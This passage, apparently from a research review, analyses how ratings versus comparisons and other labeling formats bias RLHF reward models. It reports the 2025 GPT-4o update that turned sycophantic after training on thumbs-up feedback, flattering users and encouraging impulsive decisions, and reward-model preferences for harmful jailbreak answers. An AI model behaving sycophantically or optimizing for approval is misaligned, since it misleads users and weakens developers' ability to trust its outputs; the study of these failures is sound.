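In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. Crowd workers judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in both formats. A response won if the worker preferred it in the comparison format or gave it the higher score in the rating format, and ties counted as half a win.

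In human comparisons, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model did better when people judged its choices in the format used to collect its training labels. If this pattern is real, a developer must decide which format better measures people's preferences before deciding which reward model is better.

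The evidence from the human judges is weak, though. In the ratings, the gap between the two reward models is 0.7 points, or about four instructions out of 553. The 5.9-point gap in the comparisons is larger, but with this many instructions, the standard error of a difference between two win rates could be as high as three points. The training labels came from GPT-3.5, because the researchers had too few human labels to train on. The experiment can therefore show that format effects reach a reward model from an LLM judge's labels, but not from people's labels.

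GPT-3.5's own verdicts provide stronger evidence for the first of these claims. The researchers repeated the test with reward models built on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller network. They also tried turning the ratings into comparisons before training, so that both reward models would use the same loss. These are the win rates against DaVinci-003:

| Training labels | GPT-3.5 comparing | GPT-3.5 rating |
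|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings turned into comparisons | 45.0% | 46.0% |

The ranking reversed between the two columns even when both models used the same loss, so the reward model trained on comparisons wasn't simply better. The reward models seem to have learned something about how GPT-3.5 judges in each format. But the third row doesn't isolate the format completely. Turning ratings into comparisons produced ties in 57.4% of pairs, which had to be left out of training. GPT-3.5's direct comparisons produced ties less often and on different pairs, so the reward models learned from different examples as well as different formats. Bansal and colleagues don't identify the feature responsible, but it may not be length, since they had found no preference for longer responses in either format.

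Wang and colleagues (2024) used human labels and found much less difference between ratings and comparisons. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. The comparison model reached that score only when training gave more weight to pairs on which annotators had a stronger preference. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, it scored 91.5. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

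Their annotators rated both responses and then compared them in the same task, so they had little opportunity to contradict themselves. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the later preference. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also give different weights to qualities such as length, tone and accuracy. Two models that each get about 7% of pairs wrong could disagree on up to 14% of them. RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can recognize a response that is clearly better by an agreed standard, while a change in weights would mainly affect pairs in which each response is better in some way. Researchers could look for such a change by having both reward models pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt and comparing the length, tone and accuracy of their choices.

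The closest recent experiment concerns paintings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, then trained a vision-language model to score paintings. The training labels came from the model itself. The table shows how well its ranking of the paintings matched the experts', where 1 is a perfect match:

| Training labels | Correlation with the experts' ranking |
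|---|---|
| None | 0.504 |
| The model's ratings | 0.557 |
| Majority votes from the model's comparisons | 0.628 |
| Scores calculated from the model's comparisons | 0.709 |

The models trained on comparisons scored higher, but the test may have favored them. The researchers used experts' comparisons to decide the order of the expert ranking and experts' ratings mainly to set its scale. As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the test had the same format as the labels that produced the higher scores. Scoring the same models against the experts' ratings alone would show how much this mattered.

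The most direct evidence on human labels still comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game. When the researchers changed only the question they asked labelers, the reward function learned from the new labels was usually closer to the game's true payoffs. The wording therefore affected the learned reward, though the game had only a few features to learn about.

### Random flips

To measure the effect of random labeling errors, Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the 160,800 comparisons in a public dataset. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 untouched comparisons.

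The reward margin, which is the average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one, shrank quickly. It halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa, a network with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, fell much more slowly:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correlation between score and length |
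|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts most of this. If 75% of annotators prefer the plan and 20% of labels are flipped, the plan still gets 65% of the recorded votes, and its reward margin falls from 1.1 to 0.62. Random flips bring every vote share closer to 50% without pushing any of them past it, so a model with unlimited data would have smaller margins but the same accuracy. Accuracy fell somewhat because a real model learns from a limited number of labels, and flips make those labels less informative.

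Wu describes the correlation with length as rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of the labels flipped, but the first figure is an ordinary correlation and the second is a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation peaked at 0.29 and then fell. The increase up to that point suggests that noisy labels made the reward model rely more on length, an easy feature. When half of the labels are flipped, they no longer favor long responses or anything else, so any remaining correlation with length must come from the network or the training process, not from the annotators.

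Wu also used the reward models for best-of-64 selection on 200 prompts and scored the results with the reward model trained on clean labels. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, as expected, since the labels are then random. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on 50% flipped labels, gave higher scores to the responses it selected as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than a random one. A developer who watched only the reward model's scores would think the responses were improving.

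Random flips are not a procedural artifact, because they have no direction. Wu's experiment therefore shows how much random error a reward model can tolerate, not what happens when a format favors certain responses. Another of Wu's tests comes closer to that by selecting which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's ranking of about 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% for random flips and 23% for flipping the pairs with the largest margins. This suggests that errors on close pairs, where formats disagree most often, are especially damaging. The result is puzzling, because reversing the clearest labels should do the most damage.

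Accuracy is even less useful for finding a true artifact than for finding random flips. Suppose a comparison screen makes annotators give too much weight to length. A reward model that learns this habit will predict held-out comparisons more accurately, because the same habit affected those labels. The margin may also grow. The developer could find the problem only by testing the model on labels from a different procedure.

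### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

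The case fits the account of what a reward model can learn, because agreement with the user is easy to detect from the user's message and the response. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings could therefore learn to reward agreement. A small preference for agreeable answers could then have a large effect once the language model was trained to score highly.

But it is weak evidence that changing the response format changes the target, because much else differed too. A person who clicks a thumb is usually the one who asked the question, and may have their own opinion or feelings at stake. They see one response, choose whether to give feedback, and have no instructions about what to reward. A paid annotator with a written guideline might have given the same flattery a thumbs-down. On the judgment view, the person clicking the thumb is answering a different question, closer to "Did you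 like this?" than to "Is this a good response?"

It is also unclear how much the update changed, since OpenAI's first post says thumbs data was already part of its training. The update may mainly have changed the weight given to this feedback. OpenAI did not report what each change contributed. To measure that, it would have to train versions of the model with and without the new signal, keeping everything else the same. Separating the effect of the feedback format from the effect of who gives the feedback would take another experiment, in which the same users gave thumbs ratings to a set of responses and also compared those responses with each other.

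The case is more informative about testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. Part of the test relied on the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well on it.

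## Whether aggregation, scale or mixed formats remove the effects

Averaging many labels is the usual way to reduce random error. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a common extension of this reasoning, which assumes that all inconsistencies in preference labels are minor, average out at scale, and do not affect the finished model.

### More labels on the same pair

Suppose annotators really do share a stable preference, and they prefer response A to response B by 0.3 points. The labeling format makes B look 0.5 points better than they think it is, and random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each label is a graded comparison in which positive numbers favor A, so labels scatter widely around −0.2. The average of n labels misses the true gap by an expected squared error of

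bias² + variance / n = 0.25 + 4 / n

| Labels averaged | Expected squared error | Chance that the average favors A | Same chance without the format bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 46% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.41 | 31% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 16% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Collecting 10,000 labels instead of one reduces the squared error by 94%, but it also makes the developer almost certain to pick the wrong response. The average converges to −0.2, which is closer to the true value than most single labels are but has the wrong sign.

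Averaging does better when one response is clearly superior. If annotators preferred A by 2 points, the same bias would shrink the average gap to 1.5, and 100 labels would almost always identify A as the better response. If most pairs in a dataset are like this, most of its majority verdicts will be right despite the bias. The bias still makes the gap look smaller than it is, and it can reverse the verdict on close pairs.

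Scale can also mean labeling more pairs instead of collecting more labels per pair. This helps if the format's biases can't be predicted from the text, because they then act like additional random error. But a bias toward longer responses has the same direction whenever the lengths differ, so more data would only help the reward model learn it more precisely.

### Effects that cancel

Developers can make some effects of the labeling procedure cancel out, as they do when they randomize which response appears on the left. If annotators tend to click near the right end of a scale, developers can make that end mean "best" for half of the annotators and "worst" for the other half.

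This works because each of these effects can be reversed. Swapping the sides of the screen, for example, turns a bias toward A into an equal bias toward B. Rating and choosing have no opposite versions, so if ratings give too little weight to accuracy, a developer can't offset that with a form of rating that gives it too much.

Reward models can learn a bias from how annotators read even when the order of responses is randomized. If annotators read the first response carefully and skim the second, a factual error might count fully in the first but only half as much in the second. Randomizing the order treats both responses equally, but errors then count, on average, for only 75% of what they would if annotators read both carefully. The reward model will therefore learn too small a penalty for errors.

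### Mixing formats

If no format has an exact opposite, a developer might still combine formats whose biases partly offset each other. Suppose a second format makes A look 0.1 points better than it is. The result of pooling the two formats depends on how many labels come from each:

| Share of labels from the first format | Average bias | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 80% | −0.38 | −0.08 |
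| 50% | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 20% | −0.02 | +0.28 |
| 0% | +0.10 | +0.40 |

An equal mix picks the better response. In general, when the average bias favors the worse response, a mix picks the better one only if that bias is smaller than the true gap. Here, that means the first format must supply less than two-thirds of the labels. The second format alone would have been more accurate than the equal mix, with an error of 0.1 instead of 0.2, so mixing is most useful when the developer doesn't know which format is worse.

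Mixing formats does not protect against biases that the formats share. Annotators who can't check a medical claim may be impressed by a confident tone whether they are rating or comparing. If both formats favored B by 0.5 points, every mix would too. The two formats would also agree, and a developer could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the labels were right.

Someone also has to choose the share of each format, usually for reasons that have little to do with bias, such as cost. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method for finding the best few items in a large pool using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. At each step, the method generally selects the judgment that most reduces the expected loss from a wrong selection, relative to its cost. Ratings tend to be useful early, for roughly identifying good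 items, and comparisons later, for separating the leading candidates.

This is an efficient way to spend a labeling budget if both formats measure the same underlying value, as Goldberger and Rudi assume. If the formats have different biases, the overall bias will vary across the pool with the mix of formats. Suppose comparisons are the first format in the table and make up 80% of the labels among the leading candidates but 20% elsewhere. Two responses with the same true gap between them would then be ranked in the wrong order if they were among the leaders, but correctly otherwise. Goldberger and Rudi also describe a mistake they made themselves. Ratings contain information about the average quality of the whole pool, which doesn't help to rank the items, so a method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will collect too many ratings. The mix of formats can therefore depend on a technical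 detail of the method's objective.

Statistical weighting causes a similar problem. A standard way to combine two measurements gives more weight to the one with less random error. Suppose the developer collects equal numbers of labels in the two formats, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 2. The first format then gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08. This estimate favors the wrong response because the more consistent format does and has more weight.

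When people can choose how to give feedback, they partly determine how much of each format the dataset contains. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats that choice as evidence of what they want. In its example, a person can correct a robot's path near a patch of lava or switch the robot off, and a model that accounts for why the person picked one over the other can rule out more possible goals. By the same reasoning, chatbot users who click thumbs-down may be reacting to different faults from users who write a correction, so a dataset that combines the two shouldn't be treated as if both formats had been applied to the same responses.

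### The format as hidden context

A reward model trained on pooled labels from two formats can learn a surprising ranking when the formats rank the responses differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. Its examples include the annotator's identity and the criterion the annotator applied. The response format also fits this definition.

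With unlimited labels and every pair equally likely to appear, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

Suppose 60% of the labels are comparisons, in which annotators always rank A above B and B above C. The other 40% are ratings that the developer has converted into comparisons, and these always rank B above C and C above A. The table shows how often each response wins in the pooled data:

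| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of the labels comparing A with B favor A. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have scored higher than B. The winner therefore depends on which other responses the language model happened to generate and on the share of labels from each format.

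Pooling choices also loses information about how strongly each format favors a response. If 60% of labels come from a format in which A is ahead by 0.2 points and 40% from one in which B is ahead by 1 point, B is ahead by 0.28 points on average, but A can still win most of the recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average value from choices alone. Regression can recover it if the data include the value of each response in each context, but a developer who treats ratings as those values assumes that the rating format is accurate. The average would also depend on the share of labels from each format.

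They also found that Bradley–Terry training does recover the order of the averages if the hidden context adds variation that is independent for each response and has the same distribution for all of them. Ordinary wavering might come close to meeting this condition. A format that favors long responses does not meet it, because it affects long responses differently from short ones. The training might still produce the right order in such a case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

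Their experiment used a real difference in labeling procedure. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which annotators looked for the more helpful response with others in which they looked for the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness:

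| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the labels produced a compromise that neither group of annotators had been asked for. On the judgment view, the two groups were answering different questions, so it was a mistake to train one score on both sets of labels.

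Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by training a model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when they combined the two. A developer could run the same test on two response formats. If the text explained much less of the variation for the pooled labels than for either format's labels alone, the formats would probably be rewarding different things. A low figure for one dataset would be harder to interpret, since random error and real disagreement between annotators also lower it.

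The range of scores can also be useful in training. When the researchers judged each response by the lowest score in its range, one of their models preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of cases instead of 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This caution makes sense when one of the criteria is safety, but it is less clearly right when two formats disagree about how long an answer should be, because such disagreement is not generally a reason to avoid a response.

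A developer could also tell the reward model the context of each judgment. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, where the context is a description of, for example, the user's situation or the criterion to apply. They show that the error in the predicted preference is at most the sum of two parts: the error the model would make if it knew the right context, and the difference that guessing the wrong context makes to its prediction. If the context is the labeling format, the developer knows which format produced each label and has nothing to guess during training. But the model then gives a response a separate score for each format, so the developer has to pick a format or decide how to average the scores when using the model to train a chatbot.

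### A fused score for 150 paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of Chinese paintings, is a recent attempt to combine ratings and comparisons from the same people on the same items. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 50 paintings of their type on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

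Part of this gap could come from the amount of data. Each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each quality, but usually rated it only once, on a five-level scale. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. In a fairer test, the researchers used each expert's ratings to infer which painting was better in each of the same 612 pairs. Agreement beyond chance was then 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the ratings, a smaller gap than before.

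Higher agreement does not necessarily mean less bias. If comparing paintings made all five experts focus on the most obvious difference, they would agree more because the format affected them all in the same way.

The researchers then combined the two formats, taking the order of the paintings mainly from the comparisons and fixing the 1-to-5 scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They did this once with Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after each game, and once with a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and gave the same result for 98.5% of pairs.

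This is good evidence that the choice between the two methods hardly matters, but we can infer little from it about the choice between formats, because both methods used the same comparisons, the same anchors and the same final conversion to the 1-to-5 scale. The anchors brought the scores closer together on that scale, but the two methods' rankings agreed even more closely without them, with a correlation of 0.999. Adding the anchors to either method barely changed its ranking, so any bias in the experts' comparisons would pass almost entirely into the order of the fused scores.

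The model trained on scores calculated from its own comparisons matched the fused ranking best, which might have been because that ranking came mostly from comparisons. Encouragingly, though, its advantage was nearly as large when the researchers tested the models against the experts' average ratings alone. The correlation was 0.621 for that model and 0.482 for the one trained on its own ratings. The format of the test therefore doesn't explain the advantage of comparisons in that experiment. The model's comparisons seem to have contained more usable information about an order that also appears, less clearly, in the experts' ratings.

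### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Other researchers have mixed formats more widely, but mostly with simulated people. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for simulated robot and driving tasks from six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behavior and corrections of bad behavior. A program generated all six from the task's true reward and added random noise to simulate human error. For ratings, it divided the range of possible rewards into ten equal bands and reported which band the reward fell in.

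Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single format for one simulated running robot. For a walking robot, the average did no better than a typical single format, and sometimes worse. These conditions were ideal for mixing, because no format had a bias of its own toward, say, fast or smooth movement. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain various biases, and they suggest fitting the simulated feedback to measurements of people.

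Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, found that a mix of ratings and comparisons can beat either format alone on the same budget when ranking the top items correctly matters most and the method concentrates comparisons on those items. Their model combines the formats into one set of scores by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. They also proved that changing a few labels can move the scores only by a limited amount. This protects against occasional bad labels but not against a format bias, which changes every label. Their experiments used artificial data in which both formats were based on the same true scores, so they show that mixing can reduce random error, but not that it removes format bias.

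### Richer error models

Instead of hoping that biases cancel, a developer can try to model them. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) treat each kind of feedback as a different kind of evidence about one hidden reward function. For comparisons, they use the Bradley–Terry formula. For ratings, they assume that the annotator perceives the reward with some error and reports a 1 if it falls below a first cutoff, a 2 if it falls between the first and second, and so on. The cutoffs need not be evenly spaced. The method then looks for reward functions that make all the feedback likely at once:

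P(reward | all feedback) ∝ P(reward) × P(comparisons | reward) × P(ratings | reward) × …

In simulated tasks, this worked better than learning from one kind of feedback. It can also handle some real effects of the format. If annotators are more lenient when rating, a developer who estimates the cutoffs from the ratings can lower the cutoffs and leave the reward unchanged. Adjusting the cutoffs can also account for annotators who avoid the ends of the scale.

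Multiplying the probabilities of the answers assumes that the answers are independent once the reward is known. A shared format bias violates this assumption. If ratings favor long responses, a thousand ratings all share that error, but the method counts them as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the reward.

The obvious repair is to add a term for length in each format, but this runs into a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose comparisons give length a weight of 0.4 and ratings give it a weight of 0.2. All of these explanations fit equally well:

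| True weight on length | Bias of comparisons | Bias of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | none |
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The data determine the difference between the two biases, but not how much of either weight comes from the reward. To work that out, the developer has to add an assumption, such as that comparisons are unbiased or that the two biases cancel. Assuming that they cancel gives the same answer as mixing the two formats equally.

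Ghafouri and colleagues consider richer error models the strongest form of the standard view. They accept that developers could add separate parameters for each annotator and item, and that a 75% preference for A can be a legitimate weak preference to train on. But they object that different kinds of answers need different treatment. They argue that developers should exclude or downweight answers from people with no preference, improve the question when people are constructing a preference, and fix the procedure when it causes an artifact. A single noise distribution would treat these cases as differing only in degree.

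A sufficiently rich model can answer part of this objection by estimating the probability that each label came from someone with no preference, and giving less weight to labels where that probability is high. It would need repeated labels from the same people, because a single careless click looks the same as a considered one. Background information about annotators would probably not be a good substitute, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency.

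Their second argument is that inconsistent harm ratings tend to be lenient, which a standard noise model handles badly. The PluriHarms evidence for this tendency is uncertain, and a richer model could account for the tendency anyway. Their point about interpretation is harder to answer. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers every time, so neither repeated questions nor a model of random error will reveal the misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether particular items work differently for different groups.

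New kinds of data can sometimes solve a problem that more labels can't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time people take to choose. It applies the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option, and does so faster when the preference is stronger. Suppose 70 people slightly prefer A, with a strength of 0.5, and 30 strongly prefer B, with a strength of 1.5. On average, the group prefers B by 0.1. With a threshold of 1, the model predicts that A will still win about 53% of the choices. But the people who strongly prefer B will decide in about two-thirds of the time the others take, which makes it possible to recover the group's average preference.

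Echenique and colleagues proved that their method, which combines choices with decision times, finds the average preference even if each person makes only one choice, as long as everyone has the same threshold. The method also worked on artificial data and on real choices between earlier and later payments, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however many choices there were. For AI responses, reading time could easily hide the differences in decision time. The method also addresses disagreement between people but does not address the effect of the format. If comparing responses makes length more important to people, they will choose the longer one faster, and the format's effect will look like a strong preference.

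### Crossing qualities with formats

Psychologists have a standard design, called multitrait-multimethod, for separating what a test measures from how it measures it. Annotators would judge several qualities of AI responses, such as accuracy and readability, using several labeling formats. Ideally, they would also repeat some of the judgments, and equal numbers of annotators would start with each format.

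The analysis compares correlations across many responses. Suppose that 50% of the variation in scores comes from the quality the annotators are judging, 20% from a tendency of the format to raise or lower all of a response's scores together, and 30% from random error. Suppose also that accurate responses tend to be slightly more readable, which adds 0.1 to the correlation between those two qualities. The correlations would then be:

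| Scores compared | Correlation | Source of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality, same format, asked twice | 0.7 | quality and format |
| Same quality, different formats | 0.5 | quality |
| Different qualities, same format | 0.3 | format and the link between the qualities |
| Different qualities, different formats | 0.1 | the link between the qualities |

The effect of the format is 0.2, whether calculated as 0.7 − 0.5 or as 0.3 − 0.1. If the first difference were larger, the format would also be affecting judgments of individual qualities differently. For instance, annotators might penalize factual errors more when comparing responses, without changing how they judge readability. The 0.3 missing from the top row is random error, which a developer can reduce by collecting more labels, but doing so won't reduce the 0.2 caused by the format.

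The paintings study has most of the data this analysis needs, because the same experts judged five qualities in two formats and repeated some judgments. Each expert saw 10 paintings and 30 pairs a second time, and gave the same answer for between 78% and 93% of the repeated pairs. The study's main agreement measures compare different experts within one format, but the data could also be used to check how well each expert's ratings match their own comparisons. Every expert rated the paintings before comparing them, so the effect of format would be hard to separate from that of growing familiarity. For AI responses, the data from Wang and colleagues nearly meet the same needs, but their annotators rated five qualities and made only one overall comparison.

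A crossed design still can't detect a bias that all the formats share. If a confident tone makes a response seem more accurate in both ratings and comparisons, the effect will appear in the second row of the table as part of the quality. A researcher could address this by adding a method that is unlikely to share the bias. For accuracy, specialists could check each claim against reliable sources and count the errors. For warmth or tone, any additional method would probably have to rely on people's impressions again.

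## What a target independent of the procedure could be

Suppose an annotator reliably picks the plan when comparing the two sleep answers but reliably rates the single sentence higher when reading each answer alone. A developer who wants a target that doesn't depend on the labeling procedure needs a way to decide which answer is better, or a good reason not to decide. The developer could keep only the rankings that hold in every format, correct for each format's effect, ask the annotator to resolve the conflict, or judge the answers by what happens to the people who read them. Each option makes the target independent of some procedures but not all, so it matters who chooses the procedures.

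### Rankings that hold in every format

Economists face a similar problem when a person's choices conflict and a government wants to know which policy would make that person better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on the choices that don't conflict. They call a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options, an "ancillary condition" if it may affect a choice but should not affect the evaluation. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

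The response format can serve as the ancillary condition if the higher-rated response counts as the chosen one. When the person ranks responses consistently within each format m, with scores rₘ, the definition becomes

x P* y if and only if rₘ(x) > rₘ(y) for every format m in the set M.

The annotator's two formats put different sleep answers first, so P* leaves the pair unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the person picks an option under any of the conditions in the set, P* ranks no available alternative above it. Any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs.

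They also prove that P* can't be circular. Suppose it ranked the plan above the sentence, the sentence above a third answer, and the third answer above the plan. An annotator shown all three couldn't choose the sentence while the plan was available, the third answer while the sentence was available, or the plan while the third answer was available. But the annotator has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The proof depends on data about choices among three responses, though, and many preference datasets contain only pairs, which can't rule out a circle on their own.

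In Bansal and colleagues' human data, the two formats had the same winner for only 27.3% of pairs, so P* would leave almost three-quarters unranked. Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker relation, which ranks x above y if x sometimes wins outright and the two otherwise tie. It would rank 72.3% of the pairs, because it also counts those with a winner in one format and a tie in the other. But the weaker relation can contain cycles, with x above y, y above z, and z above x. Both percentages also describe pooled verdicts, not one person's preferences.

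The word "never" is a problem when annotators are inconsistent. If an annotator picks the same response 95% of the time in every format, the chance of seeing no exception is 36% with 20 labels and less than 1% with 100. Collecting more labels would therefore leave fewer pairs ranked. To avoid this, a developer would have to apply the rule to the response the annotator usually favors in each format, which requires repeated labels.

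A bigger problem arises in training, because a reward model scores every response, including those in the pairs the developer left out. The annotator described earlier gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 when choosing and 0.5 when rating. If the developer keeps only the pairs that have the same winner under both weights, every remaining label also fits any weight in between, so a reward model could learn a weight of 0.55 or 0.65. For the two responses that tied at 0.6, a weight of 0.55 puts response B ahead and 0.65 puts A ahead. Accidents of training then decide the ranking that the developer meant to avoid. To leave the pair unranked, the developer could train a separate reward model for each format and reward a change in the language model's answer only when every score rises.

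This caution has little downside if the formats rarely disagree. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as conflicts between choices become small, their relation approaches an ordinary preference order. The relation helps least on pairs like the two sleep answers, where the developer most needs help.

### A preference recovered by modeling the format

If a latent preference lies behind both labels, a developer could try to undo the distortion from each format. But the earlier length example showed that comparing two formats reveals only the difference between their biases, not how much of either weight is bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

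They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p turns any reward function into behavior, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behavior regardless. All of these explanations fit the annotator's labels perfectly:

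| What the annotator wants | How the annotator answers |
|---|---|
| The plan | Accurately in comparisons, backward in ratings |
| The single sentence | Backward in comparisons, accurately in ratings |
| Neither answer more than the other | By a fixed habit that happens to produce these labels |
| To pick the plan in comparisons and rate the sentence higher | Accurately in both |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. The second row of the table reverses both the reward and the planner of the first. These two reversals take hardly any extra code, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple. Explanations like the last two rows are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the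 behavior.

The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that this explanation is longer, but they don't prove it.

Watching the person for longer doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. In one example, Alice has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob, and she calls instead of folding. She may want money and believe, from the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confident play, that his hand is stronger. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead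 her to call. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on that knowledge.

People nevertheless infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the case where the observer assumes that a person pursues a goal well, apart from random variation. Behavior then determines the reward except for a term that depends only on the situation. For single answers to a prompt, this term adds the same amount to every answer, so their order doesn't change. The serious ambiguity therefore comes from not knowing the person's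 biases.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses other assumptions that can resolve an ambiguity. Researchers can determine a person's reward up to a constant by observing them in two environments that respond differently enough to actions. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it requires knowing how well the person acts in both environments. Researchers can also treat the reward as known and infer something else. For example, if they assume that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, they can infer from the player's choices what the player believes about their chances.

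Developers could apply the second idea to pairs of responses whose ranking isn't in doubt. Suppose the labels for ordinary responses give length a weight of 0.4 in comparisons and 0.2 in ratings. The developer pads copies of some responses with repetition and has annotators judge them against the originals. On these pairs, length gets a weight of 0.3 in comparisons and 0.1 in ratings. If padding has no value, those weights are pure bias, and subtracting them from the original weights leaves 0.1 in both formats. This agreement is encouraging, since different figures would have shown that the correction was incomplete. But annotators may react differently to repetition than to useful detail. If both formats exaggerate the value of useful detail by the same amount, the corrected figures will agree and still be too high.

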